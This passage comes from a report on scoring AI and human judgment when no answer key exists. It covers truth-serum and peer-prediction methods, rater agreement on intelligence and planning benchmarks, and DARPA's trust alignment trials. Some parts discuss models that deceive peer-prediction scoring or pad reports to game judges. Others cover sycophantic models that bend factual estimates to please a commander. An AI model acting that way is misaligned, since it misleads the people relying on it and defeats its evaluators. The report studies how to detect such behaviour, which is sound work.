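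1. Each respondent answers the question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer.
2. The evaluator counts the share who actually gave each answer.
3. The evaluator averages the predictions for each answer, using the geometric mean.
4. The information score of an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share.

Suppose the question is whether the leader was bluffing. If respondents predicted that 25% would answer "no" and 40% do, everyone who said "no" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% said "yes", compared with a predicted 75%, so they each score ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. "No" scores higher, although it would lose a majority vote. Respondents also receive a prediction score, which is highest when their predicted shares match the actual ones.

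Honest answers get higher expected scores because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose a large group is asked whether a leader was bluffing, and everyone knows beforehand that either 60% or 20% will conclude "no", with the two cases equally likely. An analyst who concludes "no" herself puts the chance of the 60% case at 75%, so she expects half the group to agree with her. Her colleagues who conclude "yes" expect only a third of the group to say "no". Their predictions pull the average down, so she expects "no" to be surprisingly common. Her expected information score is about 0.11 if she answers "no" and −0.19 if she switches to "yes". Her colleagues also do better by answering honestly, with an expected score of about 0.05 instead of −0.28.

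This result assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and that they form their own opinions independently given that distribution. Analysts who read each other's drafts would violate the independence assumption. It also assumes that people with different opinions expect different results from the group, that the group is large, and that everyone tries to maximise their score while expecting the others to be honest. Even when all these assumptions hold, a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe scores as well as an honest one.

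An evaluator could apply the truth serum to confidence by offering terms such as "likely" and "almost certainly" as the possible answers. An analyst who believes "likely" but writes "almost certainly" to impress a superior should expect a lower score. The method therefore discourages exaggeration, but it doesn't discourage sincere overconfidence, because an analyst who really believes "almost certainly" on thin evidence has no reason to expect a better score from changing her answer.

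### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring uses forecasts by skilled people in place of the missing outcome. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for questions that nobody will be able to resolve. Two groups of good forecasters work separately, and each forecaster earns a score for predicting the other group's median forecast. If the groups can't communicate, forecasters can usually predict that median best by making their own careful estimate of the answer.

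In one of their studies, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate on resolvable questions as forecasters scored on the outcomes. In another, they used the method to estimate how many deaths different COVID-19 policies would prevent, which nobody can observe directly. The first study is good evidence that the incentive works, but it can't show that the estimates in the second were right.

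The method also discourages people from using what only they know. Suppose an analyst has a private source and believes an attack is 90% likely, but expects the other group's median to be 75%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, her best answer is 75%. For a language model, an evaluator could use a panel of proven human forecasters as the second group and measure how far the model's confidence differs from theirs. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, although the model might be right.

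### Peer prediction with language models

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for comparing language models without an answer key. The method takes models three at a time and has each judge the other two, on the principle that an expert and a merely knowledgeable person can both spot a novice. Repeating this across many triplets reliably recovered the true rankings on summaries, multiple-choice questions and dialogue.

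Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a third model, which they call the expert, to predict someone else's answer. The score is

ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer)

where the expert supplies both probabilities. If reading model A's answer raises the probability that the expert gives to model B's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, model A earns ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 0.92. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. Because it can't solve the problem alone, it relies more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer then does more damage to its predictions. In their tests, language models that judged quality directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was over 100 times.

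Average peer prediction scores had a correlation with average accuracy of 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 on general knowledge, where models tended to score higher when they were less accurate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models start from more similar beliefs in science and mathematics, as the theory requires. Intelligence questions about motives and politics are probably more like the humanities than mathematics.

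The choice of expert also matters. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers recommend choosing the expert on a small set of tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth before an evaluator can rely on it.

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask a judge model whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same news article, rather than which response is better. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the judge recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects, minus 1. A judge that recognises 85% of same-source pairs and rejects 90% of mismatched pairs gives a score of 0.75, while guessing gives about zero.

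Scoring reports by the information they share with one another resists one kind of gaming. If a model alters its report without consulting the source again, the change can remove shared information but can't add any, a result known as the data processing inequality. Robertson and Koyejo tested about 30 ways of responding, including faithful, lazy and deliberately distorted ones, in each of ten domains. A pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one faulty response 70–77% of the time for translation and summaries, but only 54% of the time for peer reviews of scientific papers, where chance is 50%. Of the ten domains, peer review is arguably the closest to intelligence assessment.

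Robertson and Koyejo also tried to confuse the judge on one set of summaries by altering capital letters or inserting meaningless patterns. The figure stayed above 70%, but when the same model was asked to judge quality, it fell to 54–67%, even with the source text provided. They did not test a model that packs its report with details from the source, useful or not, to increase the overlap. They acknowledge that this might raise the model's score while making the report worse.

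Measures of shared information have a more basic weakness. They can show that a model has read its sources faithfully, but not that it has stated the right degree of certainty. Suppose a model always gives 95% when the evidence warrants 70%, and 85% when it warrants 60%. Anyone who knew this habit could convert the numbers back, so the model's reports contain as much information as well-calibrated ones would. A perfect measure of shared information would give both the same score.

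### Training against sycophancy with the truth serum

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train models rather than test them. For each true-or-false question, the model saw a user's opinion and produced 64 responses, which served as the respondents. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how people would answer. Training then favoured the responses with the highest truth-serum scores, without using the correct answers.

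Before training, the main model, SmolLM3-3B, changed 23% of its answers when a user voiced an opinion. After training, it changed 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But three of the five models tested barely changed on this test, and each was trained only once. The tests also don't show whether the model became less willing to accept good evidence, as the models in the study by Shapira and colleagues did when instructed not to defer.

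The theory explains these results only partly. On SmolLM3-3B, rewarding predictions alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much as rewarding the full score, even though the prediction score doesn't depend on the answer given. A variant of the truth serum with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups did not significantly reduce sycophancy, while another with a weaker guarantee did. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the reduction comes from giving rarer answers higher rewards.

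Two training runs also failed in a way the sycophancy score could not detect. The models began giving the same answer to every question, so a user's opinion never changed it and they appeared perfectly independent. The researchers noticed because accuracy fell to about 50%, which they could measure only because they had the correct answers. They warn that the reward moves a model towards what it already believes and would therefore preserve a mistaken belief.

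### When models share the same mistake

The main objection to peer prediction is that models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Suppose nine models are each right on 80% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose a falsehood common in their training data makes all nine wrong on 15% of the questions. They err independently on the rest, and each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong on about 15% of the questions, and adding a hundred more models with the same training data wouldn't help.

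Agreement between models can still be informative when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested several ways of choosing the best of 12 solutions to a problem. Using agreement among different models worked better than using a single model as a checker or taking the original model's most frequent answer. The paper attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors, and finds that their shared mistakes set a minimum error rate. The researchers could measure that minimum because their benchmarks have known answers, but nobody can measure it for questions about a leader's intentions.

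A study of political parties in the Middle East and North Africa is closer to intelligence work. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models from eight laboratories place parties on scales such as attitude to the role of religion in the state. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gara warns that this shows only that the ratings are reproducible. The models may all have learned from the same English-language media coverage, and no statistic calculated from their answers alone can reveal a bias they share.

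The overall statistic, alpha, can barely change even when many of a model's ratings are wrong. In the first version of the study, 154 of one model's 961 ratings were attached to the wrong parties. Correcting them raised alpha on one version of the measure only from 0.86 to 0.87.

Discussion can lead models to agree confidently on false claims, as *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found in some groups of small models. An evaluator should therefore collect answers before any discussion, which the truth serum's independence assumption also requires.

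The truth serum offers some protection against a mistake most raters make, as long as a minority recognises it. Suppose 70% of raters take a decoy for a real jammer and 30% recognise it as a decoy. If those 30% also predict that most others will be fooled, the average predicted share of "decoy" answers might be only 15%. "Decoy" then scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 0.69, while "jammer" scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85) = −0.19. But if every rater falls for the decoy and predicts that all the others will too, they all score zero, and the scores don't reveal the mistake.

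Qiu and colleagues found a related problem when they tested their method on four copies of the same model, some of them deliberately deceptive. Honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. In another test with a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when half the copies were deceptive. The honest copies gave their real answers in both tests, so neither test shows what happens when the honest answers share an error.

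The objection is therefore right that agreement alone is not evidence of accuracy, and this applies to confidence as much as to facts. If nine models have all learned to write "almost certainly" where the evidence supports "likely", peer prediction will not detect the overconfidence. Raters with different information, such as analysts who have read reports that the models have not, are more likely to expose it. In an early pilot, Gara found that making a model rate parties from cited documents instead of from memory changed its ratings more than switching to another model did. If that holds more widely, an evaluator who wants independent opinions should vary the evidence before adding more models.

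## Whether disagreement among experts is error or a range of sound answers

Experts who grade the same work often disagree. Suppose ten officers mark a plan out of 10. Five who care most about speed give it 9, while five who worry about the aircrews give it 3. The average is 6, which none of them would give.

Whether an average score of 6 is fair depends on why the officers disagree. If the plan has one correct score and each officer misjudges it somewhat, their errors partly cancel out, and the average is a better estimate than most of the individual scores. But if competent officers can reasonably weigh speed and safety differently, the average hides that the plan is excellent by one standard and poor by the other, which is what the commander most needs to know.

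The same question arises when a language model disagrees with most experts. The model is probably wrong if disagreement is error, but its answer may match that of a respectable minority if experts can soundly differ.

### How well trained raters agreed on intelligence reports

An experiment at the University of Melbourne measured how consistently people apply the US rating scale for Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for intelligence reports. Fifteen raters each marked the same 64 reports over four days. They had research training in the arts or humanities and experience of marking essays, but had never used the standards before. In a two-hour session, they discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the criteria, and then they marked alone.

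The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the reports:

ICC = variance between reports ÷ (variance between reports + variance from raters and chance)

A value of 1 means that all raters gave each report the same mark. The value for a single rater was 0.37, so about 63% of the variation came from who did the marking and from chance. By the usual convention, this is poor agreement, since values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. The version of the statistic used here also counts a consistently strict rater as disagreeing, even if she ranks the reports in the same order as everyone else.

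Averaging several raters' marks helps, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

R = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For three raters, this gives 3 × 0.366 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.366) = 0.63. The predictions come close to what the researchers found:

| Raters averaged | Predicted reliability | Reliability found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.37 |
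| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The researchers recommend at least three raters per report. That is a bare minimum, because the 95% interval for groups of three ran from 0.42 to 0.80. An agency would need six raters to reach 0.75, according to the formula.

Improving the scale could remove much of the need for extra raters. When the researchers dropped the criterion on visual information, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as it would from doubling the number of raters. Much of the disagreement therefore came from one criterion that raters couldn't apply consistently, which looks like error.

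The gain from averaging doesn't show that all the disagreement was error, because the Spearman-Brown formula works just as well when raters differ on principle. A second panel of ten officers from the same service would probably also average about 6, because about half of them would care most about speed. A reliability of 0.90 means that another group of 15 similar raters would produce much the same averages, but it doesn't show that those averages are closer to the truth or that a true answer exists.

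The raters' comments support both explanations, error and a range of sound answers. Some raters struggled to choose between "fair" and "good" when a report fell between the two descriptions, and averaging deals well with that. Others described a difference of principle. A rater who treated the criteria as a checklist would give credit for weak evidence that a rater more concerned with quality would mark as poor, and reading more carefully would not make them agree.

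The problems in the experiment were also simpler than those in real intelligence work, because each came with all the information needed to solve it. Real reports would probably produce more disagreement. Experienced assessors might be more consistent than humanities graduates, but the experiment can't show by how much.

### Agreement among planners and with a judge model

In *MA-Bench*'s expert study, four planners with formal training in joint military planning gave narrower, pass/fail verdicts. Each planner graded 19 items on each of ten briefs, for 190 verdicts. They split two against two on 26 of the 190.

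With pass/fail verdicts, some agreement happens by luck. Two graders who each fail 90% of briefs at random will agree 82% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two graders, was 0.42 for the four planners. For pairs of planners, kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.60.

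*MA-Bench* then compared its judge model with the planners' majority on the 164 verdicts that had one. The two sides agreed on 78%. The planners failed 66% of these items and the judge failed 57%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.66 × 0.57 + 0.34 × 0.43 = 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.54. The average conceals large differences between types of item:

| Type of item | Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa |
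|---|---|---|---|
| Critically important requirement | 51 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Important requirement | 47 | 85% | 0.65 |
| Slightly important requirement | 24 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Detrimental move | 20 | 70% | 0.37 |
| Critically detrimental move | 22 | 64% | 0.21 |

The items on wrong moves matter most for overconfidence. The published percentages imply that, under the benchmark's grading convention, the judge found a wrong move in 19 of the 42 verdicts, while the planners' majority found one in 7 of them. Six verdicts were in both groups. If the planners were right, the judge was far too ready to mark the models' moves as wrong.

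Some of these disagreements may come from how the items were worded. A brief "passes" an item on a wrong move if it made the mistake, and in their notes the graders attributed much of the confusion to this reversal. The researchers later corrected 13 items that were worded the other way round, before they graded the benchmark itself. With only 22 verdicts, chance alone could also shift the kappa of 0.21 by about 0.4 in either direction.

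### Why weak agreement limits the testing of a judge

When experts disagree, even a perfect judge model will disagree with some of them. Suppose every item has a right verdict, half the right verdicts are passes, and each planner independently gets 83% of them right. Two planners will then agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of items, a kappa of 0.44, which is close to the average pairwise kappa of 0.43 in *MA-Bench*. A perfect judge would agree with each planner on only 83% of items, a kappa of 0.66. A flawed judge that shared the planners' habits could agree with them more often than the perfect one.

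Taking the majority of several planners reduces this problem but makes some comparisons misleading. The judge's kappa of 0.54 with the majority is higher than the planners' 0.43 with one another, but a majority is steadier than a single planner, and the 0.54 leaves out the 26 tied verdicts, which were presumably among the hardest. The researchers also chose the judge's prompt using the same sample. A fairer test compares both the judge and one planner with the majority of the other three planners. Averaged over the four possible groupings, kappa was 0.46 for the judge and 0.52 for the planner left out, so the judge agreed with the majority slightly less than another planner would have.

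*MA-Bench* admits a judge only if its kappa with the expert majority is at least as high as the experts' average kappa with one another. This is reasonable, but the less the experts agree, the easier the test becomes. If they disagree because several verdicts are sound, the calculation of a perfect judge's score is also invalid, because there is no single set of right verdicts to match.

Most of the disagreement in this study was probably error. The planners graded without the packet of source documents and had the pass and fail conditions in front of them. They judged only whether a brief met a requirement that other experts had already written, not what the crisis in Cuba required. The judge also agreed with them about equally well on stated, synthesised and inferred items, with kappas of 0.53, 0.56 and 0.51. If the planners had been drawing on their own views of good planning, agreement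 should have been clearly lower on the inferred items.

Reasonable disagreements among the experts about planning would have shown up earlier, when they decided what belonged in the rubric. To find these disagreements, two teams could write separate rubrics for the same packet and use them to grade the same briefs. If the teams ranked the models differently, part of each model's score would depend on which team's rubric the evaluator used.

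### The case for a range of sound answers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, built its In the Moment programme on the view that competent experts can rightly differ. The programme started with triage, where medics decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone at once.

Two equally skilled medics might examine the same casualties and make different choices. One treats the most badly injured soldier, while the other treats three soldiers with moderate injuries because that will probably save more lives. If they agree on every patient's chances, more evidence won't settle their disagreement. Averaging their choices could be worse than following either, since dividing scarce blood among all four patients might save none of them. A test that accepted only the more popular choice would always mark the other medic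 wrong, even if her reasoning contained no mistake.

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) takes its approach from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the program's outlines fall within that range over many trials, researchers consider its performance comparable to the experts'. DARPA's In the Moment program applies the same idea to decisions.

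The comparison with medical imaging is limited because an organ has a real edge, so the differences between experts' outlines of it are mostly error. A program whose outlines fall within that spread is about as good as the experts, who may still be wrong. In triage, DARPA wants the spread among experts to represent legitimate differences in priorities. That interpretation needs separate justification, because a statistic that measures how well a program matches the experts can't show whether their differences are legitimate.

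### Decision-maker attributes and alignment scores

The programme describes each person by a set of key decision-maker attributes. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* defines an attribute as something other than competence or expertise that shapes an expert's difficult decisions. Examples include values, how much information someone needs before deciding, and how they handle uncertainty. DARPA has no fixed list and looks for attributes that predict trust.

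The programme's evaluation team, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

- Merit focus is how far a medic favours patients who were not to blame for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far she favours patients from her own unit.
- Personal safety is how much weight she gives to danger to herself.
- Search or stay is how readily she leaves current patients to look for others.

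Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe how such a test works:

1. Each participant makes choices in a series of dilemmas written to bring out one attribute.
2. The researchers turn those choices into a profile that records how strongly and how consistently the person shows the attribute.
3. Developers set AI systems to decide like someone with a given profile.
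4. A program calculates how closely each system's decisions match the participant's profile.
5. The participant sees the decisions, without knowing that an AI made them, and rates how far she trusts the decision-maker and would delegate to it.

The simplest alignment score is 1 minus the gap between the system's average on an attribute and the target. Kitware (2025), a software company that builds decision-makers for the programme, uses this score. If the target is a medic's merit focus of 0.8 and the system averages 0.5, the score is 0.7.

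An average can't distinguish a medic who always takes a middle course from one who alternates between extremes. Cohn and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the person's pattern of choices, Q the system's, and M the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ × Σ P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

The divergence is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Suppose a medic chooses to save the larger number in 80% of dilemmas. A system that makes that choice in 50% has a divergence of about 0.07 from her, and one that makes it in 10% has a divergence of about 0.40.

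### What the evaluations found

Developers can steer language models towards a person's priorities fairly reliably. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tried this on triage questions with small open models from the Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2 families. Kitware later reported that its system improved the average alignment score by 31% over a baseline with no target. McVay and colleagues found that systems given a target matched it significantly better than the baseline did on all four attributes, and that the advantage held for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

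The evidence that likeness leads to trust is weaker. In the first structured trial that Cohn and colleagues describe, with 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics, alignment scores did not significantly predict trust. In a later trial with shorter scenarios and an added measure of each patient's injuries, alignment on the priority given to saving the most lives predicted trust and delegation, but alignment on patients' later quality of life did not clearly do so. Alignment on both attributes predicted trust only after the researchers developed a new way to measure the attributes and rescored the later trial. Because they developed this method after a disappointing result, a new trial is needed to confirm it.

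McVay and colleagues report a larger study, with 64 military medical staff. Alignment correlated with trust at about 0.22, so it accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. When participants had to choose between a system set to resemble them and the baseline, they chose the one that resembled them 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because someone with a slight but steady preference will pick the same side in nearly every forced choice.

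British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025. According to ParaData, a website on British airborne forces, they reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities were either similar to or different from their own, and learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI. The account does not include results.

These trials support the view that some disagreement is more than noise. McVay and colleagues report that a participant's answers to the written dilemmas predicted whom she treated and evacuated first in virtual reality. Random slips would not carry over between settings, but prejudices and bad habits would, so a stable difference between experts may still be due to error.

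### Likeness to a trusted person is not correctness

Making a language model decide more like someone with particular values doesn't make it a better medic. *ALIGN* (2025), which steers models by changing their instructions, includes a scenario with two casualties, a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief has the more serious injuries, and the baseline model treats him first. A model set to give great weight to "moral desert" treats the other person first, because he has more "moral merit".

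Some answers that experts give fall outside the range of sound ones. The First Geneva Convention, for instance, allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. Favouring one's own unit may be defensible as a tie-breaker between similar injuries, but a medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy breaks the rule. A model that copied him would get a perfect alignment score. The score is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator has first decided which people, and which of their habits, a model should copy.

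Alignment scores also exclude skill by design, since DARPA defines the attributes as separate from competence. A model could share a medic's priorities and still misjudge who is bleeding to death. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that decisions to delegate should weigh a system's values together with the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions available to it. Trust ratings don't separate these three factors. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as AI that "we're willing to trust" and would not be foolish to trust, but the published trials mainly test whether people are willing to trust it.

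The gap is wider for intelligence assessments than for triage. How much risk to accept depends partly on values, and a model may properly adopt the commander's, but whether a signal comes from a jammer is a question of fact. If a model is scored on how closely it matches a commander's handling of uncertainty, one set to resemble an overconfident commander will score well by being overconfident too. This would be common, since officials in the NATO survey were often wrong when they felt sure.

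### How to tell shared priorities from flattery

A model set to resemble a chosen commander will often agree with him, and so will a model that flatters him, so he may trust both. The two differ in what they change to reach agreement. Shared priorities should affect a model's recommendations but not its estimates of the facts.

An evaluator can test whether a model keeps its factual estimates separate from its user's priorities by having it imitate two commanders with opposite priorities and giving it the same casualties each time. The model may treat the casualties in a different order, but its estimates of their chances of survival should stay the same. If it gives a wounded thief a 40% chance of living under one commander and 70% under the other, it is changing its estimates to suit the commander. The same test works for a flight plan. A cautious commander may get a longer route than a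 bold one, but the estimated probability that a detected signal comes from a jammer shouldn't change.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) offers another useful design. Researchers built three AI advisers from each participant's values. One matched both the decision those values favour and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. A military version could show whether commanders prefer an adviser that reasons as they do, even when it reaches an unwelcome conclusion, or one that simply endorses their choice.

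Accepting a range of answers also lets a model tell users what they want to hear and still pass. Suppose qualified analysts put the chance of an attack anywhere from 40% to 80%. A model could say 80% to a commander who expects an attack and 40% to one who doesn't, and both answers would fall within the experts' range. Only a paired test, which keeps the evidence the same and changes what the user expects, would detect the 40-percentage-point shift.

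This matters more as people check less. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, includes "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect.

### Regrading and discussion

The simplest way to find out whether disagreement is noise is to have each rater grade the same work again, in a different order and after enough time to forget the first grades. If a planner's kappa with her own earlier grades is 0.45, barely higher than her kappa with colleagues, most of the disagreement between planners is noise, and averaging is the right response. If her kappa with herself is 0.90 and her kappa with colleagues is still low, she and her colleagues differ in some lasting way.

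The Melbourne researchers chose to measure whether different raters agreed, not whether each rater was consistent, so their results can't be divided like this. *MA-Bench* repeated the grading with its judge model, and the judge's kappa with the planners changed by only 0.004. That rules out much random variation in the judge, but it doesn't explain why the planners disagreed with each other.

A lasting difference can still be error, since a planner who misreads an item will probably misread it again a month later. The next step is to give the raters the same evidence, let them explain their verdicts to one another, and have them grade again. If one planner changes her mind because a colleague points to a paragraph she missed, the disagreement was error. If both accept the same facts and one still puts the crews' safety ahead of speed, they disagree about priorities, and the commander should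 settle that.

Discussion can also produce false agreement, especially when raters differ in rank. Raters should therefore record their verdicts privately before and after discussion, with the reason for any change. Those reasons help distinguish a rater who had overlooked the fuel figures from one who gave way because a colonel seemed sure. Agreement reached in discussion also may not last. The Melbourne raters settled their differences over the sample reports during training, yet a single rater's reliability on the 64 reports was only 0.37.

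Experts can also still disagree about facts after discussing them. Two analysts may read the same reports and put the chance of an attack at 40% and 80%, because they trust the sources differently or started with different views of the adversary. Both may have reasoned well, but they are estimating the same thing, unlike two medics with different priorities, so a record of their forecasts on similar questions could show whose estimates deserve more weight. Until such a record exists, the average of 60% is a reasonable working figure. The commander should also see the 40% and the 80%, and a model that reports only the 60% should lose marks for concealing the disagreement.

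## Whether well-graded analysis is more often right

Experts could agree on every grade and still prefer the reports that turn out to be wrong. Grades can replace a missing answer only if better-graded analysis is right more often. An evaluator can check this only on questions that eventually get an answer.

### The agencies' bet on method

Psychologists Tetlock and Mellers wrote in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that US intelligence agencies have placed a "massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow the agencies' process standards judge more accurately. They pointed out that the agencies could test this with records they already hold, by comparing supervisors' ratings of how analysts work with the accuracy of the analysts' later judgments. The ratings might not predict accuracy, for example if managers favour analysts whose opinions they share. Tetlock and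 Mellers also saw no evidence that structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step procedures that agencies teach to counter bias, have the benefits that the training courses assume.

One reply is that the benefits are obvious. Richards Heuer devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a well-known technique in which the analyst compares each piece of evidence with several explanations. When colleagues suggested testing it in 2010, he doubted that anyone needed an experiment to show that it helps to start with several hypotheses. If a test didn't replicate exactly how intelligence agencies use the technique, he said, he would be inclined to ignore it and "stick with my common sense judgment" (quoted in Mandel and Tetlock, 2018, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*).

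Sound method has value even when the answer proves wrong. Tetlock and Mellers warn of outcome bias, the habit of judging decisions by how they turned out instead of how carefully people made them. A well-documented report is also easier to correct. If a source turns out to be a fabricator, the staff knows which judgments to withdraw.

That is a good reason to grade reports, but it doesn't answer the charge, which is about average accuracy. Over hundreds of judgments, a better method should be more accurate. If it isn't, a high grade still shows that a report is easy to check and revise, but it gives a commander no extra reason to believe the conclusion.

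### Testing a prescribed technique

In an experiment Mandel and Tetlock describe, intelligence analysts trained in Heuer's technique used it to estimate the probabilities of several hypotheses, while untrained analysts from the same cohort reasoned as they liked. The trained group's estimates were significantly less coherent and more prone to unpacking effects, in which a possibility seems more likely once someone lists its parts. For example, an analyst might give an attack a 40% chance, but give an attack by sea 30% and an attack by any other route 25%, which adds up to 55%.

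Mandel and Tetlock don't give the size of the difference, and the finding covers only one technique on one kind of task. Coherence is also only a rough guide to accuracy. But the same research found that accuracy improved substantially when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules and then averaged them across analysts. They did this after the analysts had finished, and it didn't require the analysts to use any particular method.

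The technique may have performed poorly because it never defines "consistency" between evidence and hypothesis. One analyst may rate how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, while another rates how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. Both will produce a complete table, and a grader checking for an analysis of alternatives could give both full marks.

Mandel and Tetlock also suspect that analysts become too cautious when their training warns only against overconfidence, which would fit the underconfidence in the Canadian forecasts. Graders who reward every added qualification could also make a language model too cautious.

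### What the Directive 203 experiment can and can't show

IARPA's CREATE programme built online platforms where teams could reason through a problem together. When ODNI announced the programme, it expected the tools to help analysts produce analysis that was more accurate as well as better supported. In its summary, IARPA says structured techniques promise greater rigour and transparency, which a report can have without being right.

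The 64 reports in the Melbourne experiment came from one of these platforms. They answered four invented problems, and Marcoci and colleagues note that evaluators can judge solutions to such problems against a standard. The Melbourne researchers could therefore, in principle, have compared the marks with the right answers, but they left this to later work.

The researchers found that the criterion "makes accurate judgments" correlated little with the other seven. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the criteria rise and fall together and equals 1 when they do so perfectly, averaged 0.61 with all eight criteria and 0.64 without that one. This doesn't show that good reasoning and accuracy are unrelated, because the criterion seems to concern how plainly a report states its judgments, not whether they prove true.

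More worryingly, one rater described a report that did not address the question but scored very highly because it presented a clear analytic message.

### Grades compared with outcomes in forecasting tournaments

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses data from a tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which people forecast geopolitical events and often explained their forecasts in writing. In the last season, the organisers showed selected explanations to other forecasters, who rated their usefulness from 1 to 5 against a checklist of good forecasting practice. The raters had forecast the same questions but didn't see the writer's probability. The comparison covers 5,190 explanations on 87 questions.

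Karvetski and colleagues measured each forecast's accuracy by how far its Brier score beat the median of the preceding 11 forecasts on the same question, so writers gained nothing from choosing easy questions. They then repeated the comparison on 42,809 explanations from a newer experiment. Its questions resolved in summer 2025, and its raters judged how helpful each explanation was.

They also had GPT-4o score each explanation for sixty markers of good or bad reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. A statistical model weighted the markers by how well they had predicted accuracy in earlier seasons. The table shows the correlations with accuracy.

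| Measure | Tournament, single forecasts | Tournament, forecasters | Newer experiment, single forecasts | Newer experiment, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Markers scored by GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Forecasts with better-rated explanations tended to be more accurate, but the link was very weak for single forecasts. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.19 for under 4%. Luck explains part of this weakness, since even a forecaster's record from the previous season correlated on average at only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Disagreement among raters explains little of it. Two raters' scores correlated at about 0.33, but each explanation received about 11 ratings on average, and the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of the mean of 11 ratings at about 0.85.

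The link between grades and accuracy is much stronger for forecasters than for single forecasts because averaging over many questions removes much of the luck. Grades may therefore help an evaluator choose between two models but be of little use to a commander deciding whether to trust a particular report. Even the choice between models is uncertain, because the link may be weaker among models than among people. Forecasters who revised their forecasts more often were also more accurate, and such diligent people may simply write better explanations. Effort may vary less between models than between volunteers.

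Ratings were also more useful for identifying bad work than for picking out the best. Within the lowest-rated third of explanations in the tournament, higher ratings went with more accurate forecasts, but there was no detectable relationship within the middle or top third. If a language model's reports all look competent, most of them may fall in the range where a higher grade doesn't indicate greater accuracy.

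The most important result on overconfidence comes from Karvetski and colleagues. When they considered all the features of an explanation together, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, but it had almost no effect on the ratings. The comparison is a little unfair to the raters, who had less chance to object to an extreme forecast because, unlike GPT-4o, they couldn't see the probability.

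The raters were broadly right about what makes reasoning good. They tended to favour features that went with accuracy, such as concrete reasoning, and to mark down gut feeling and oversimplification, but they misjudged how much weight each feature deserved. An evaluator could correct this by setting a rubric's weights from questions with known outcomes. *MA-Bench* instead uses weights that experts set by judgment.

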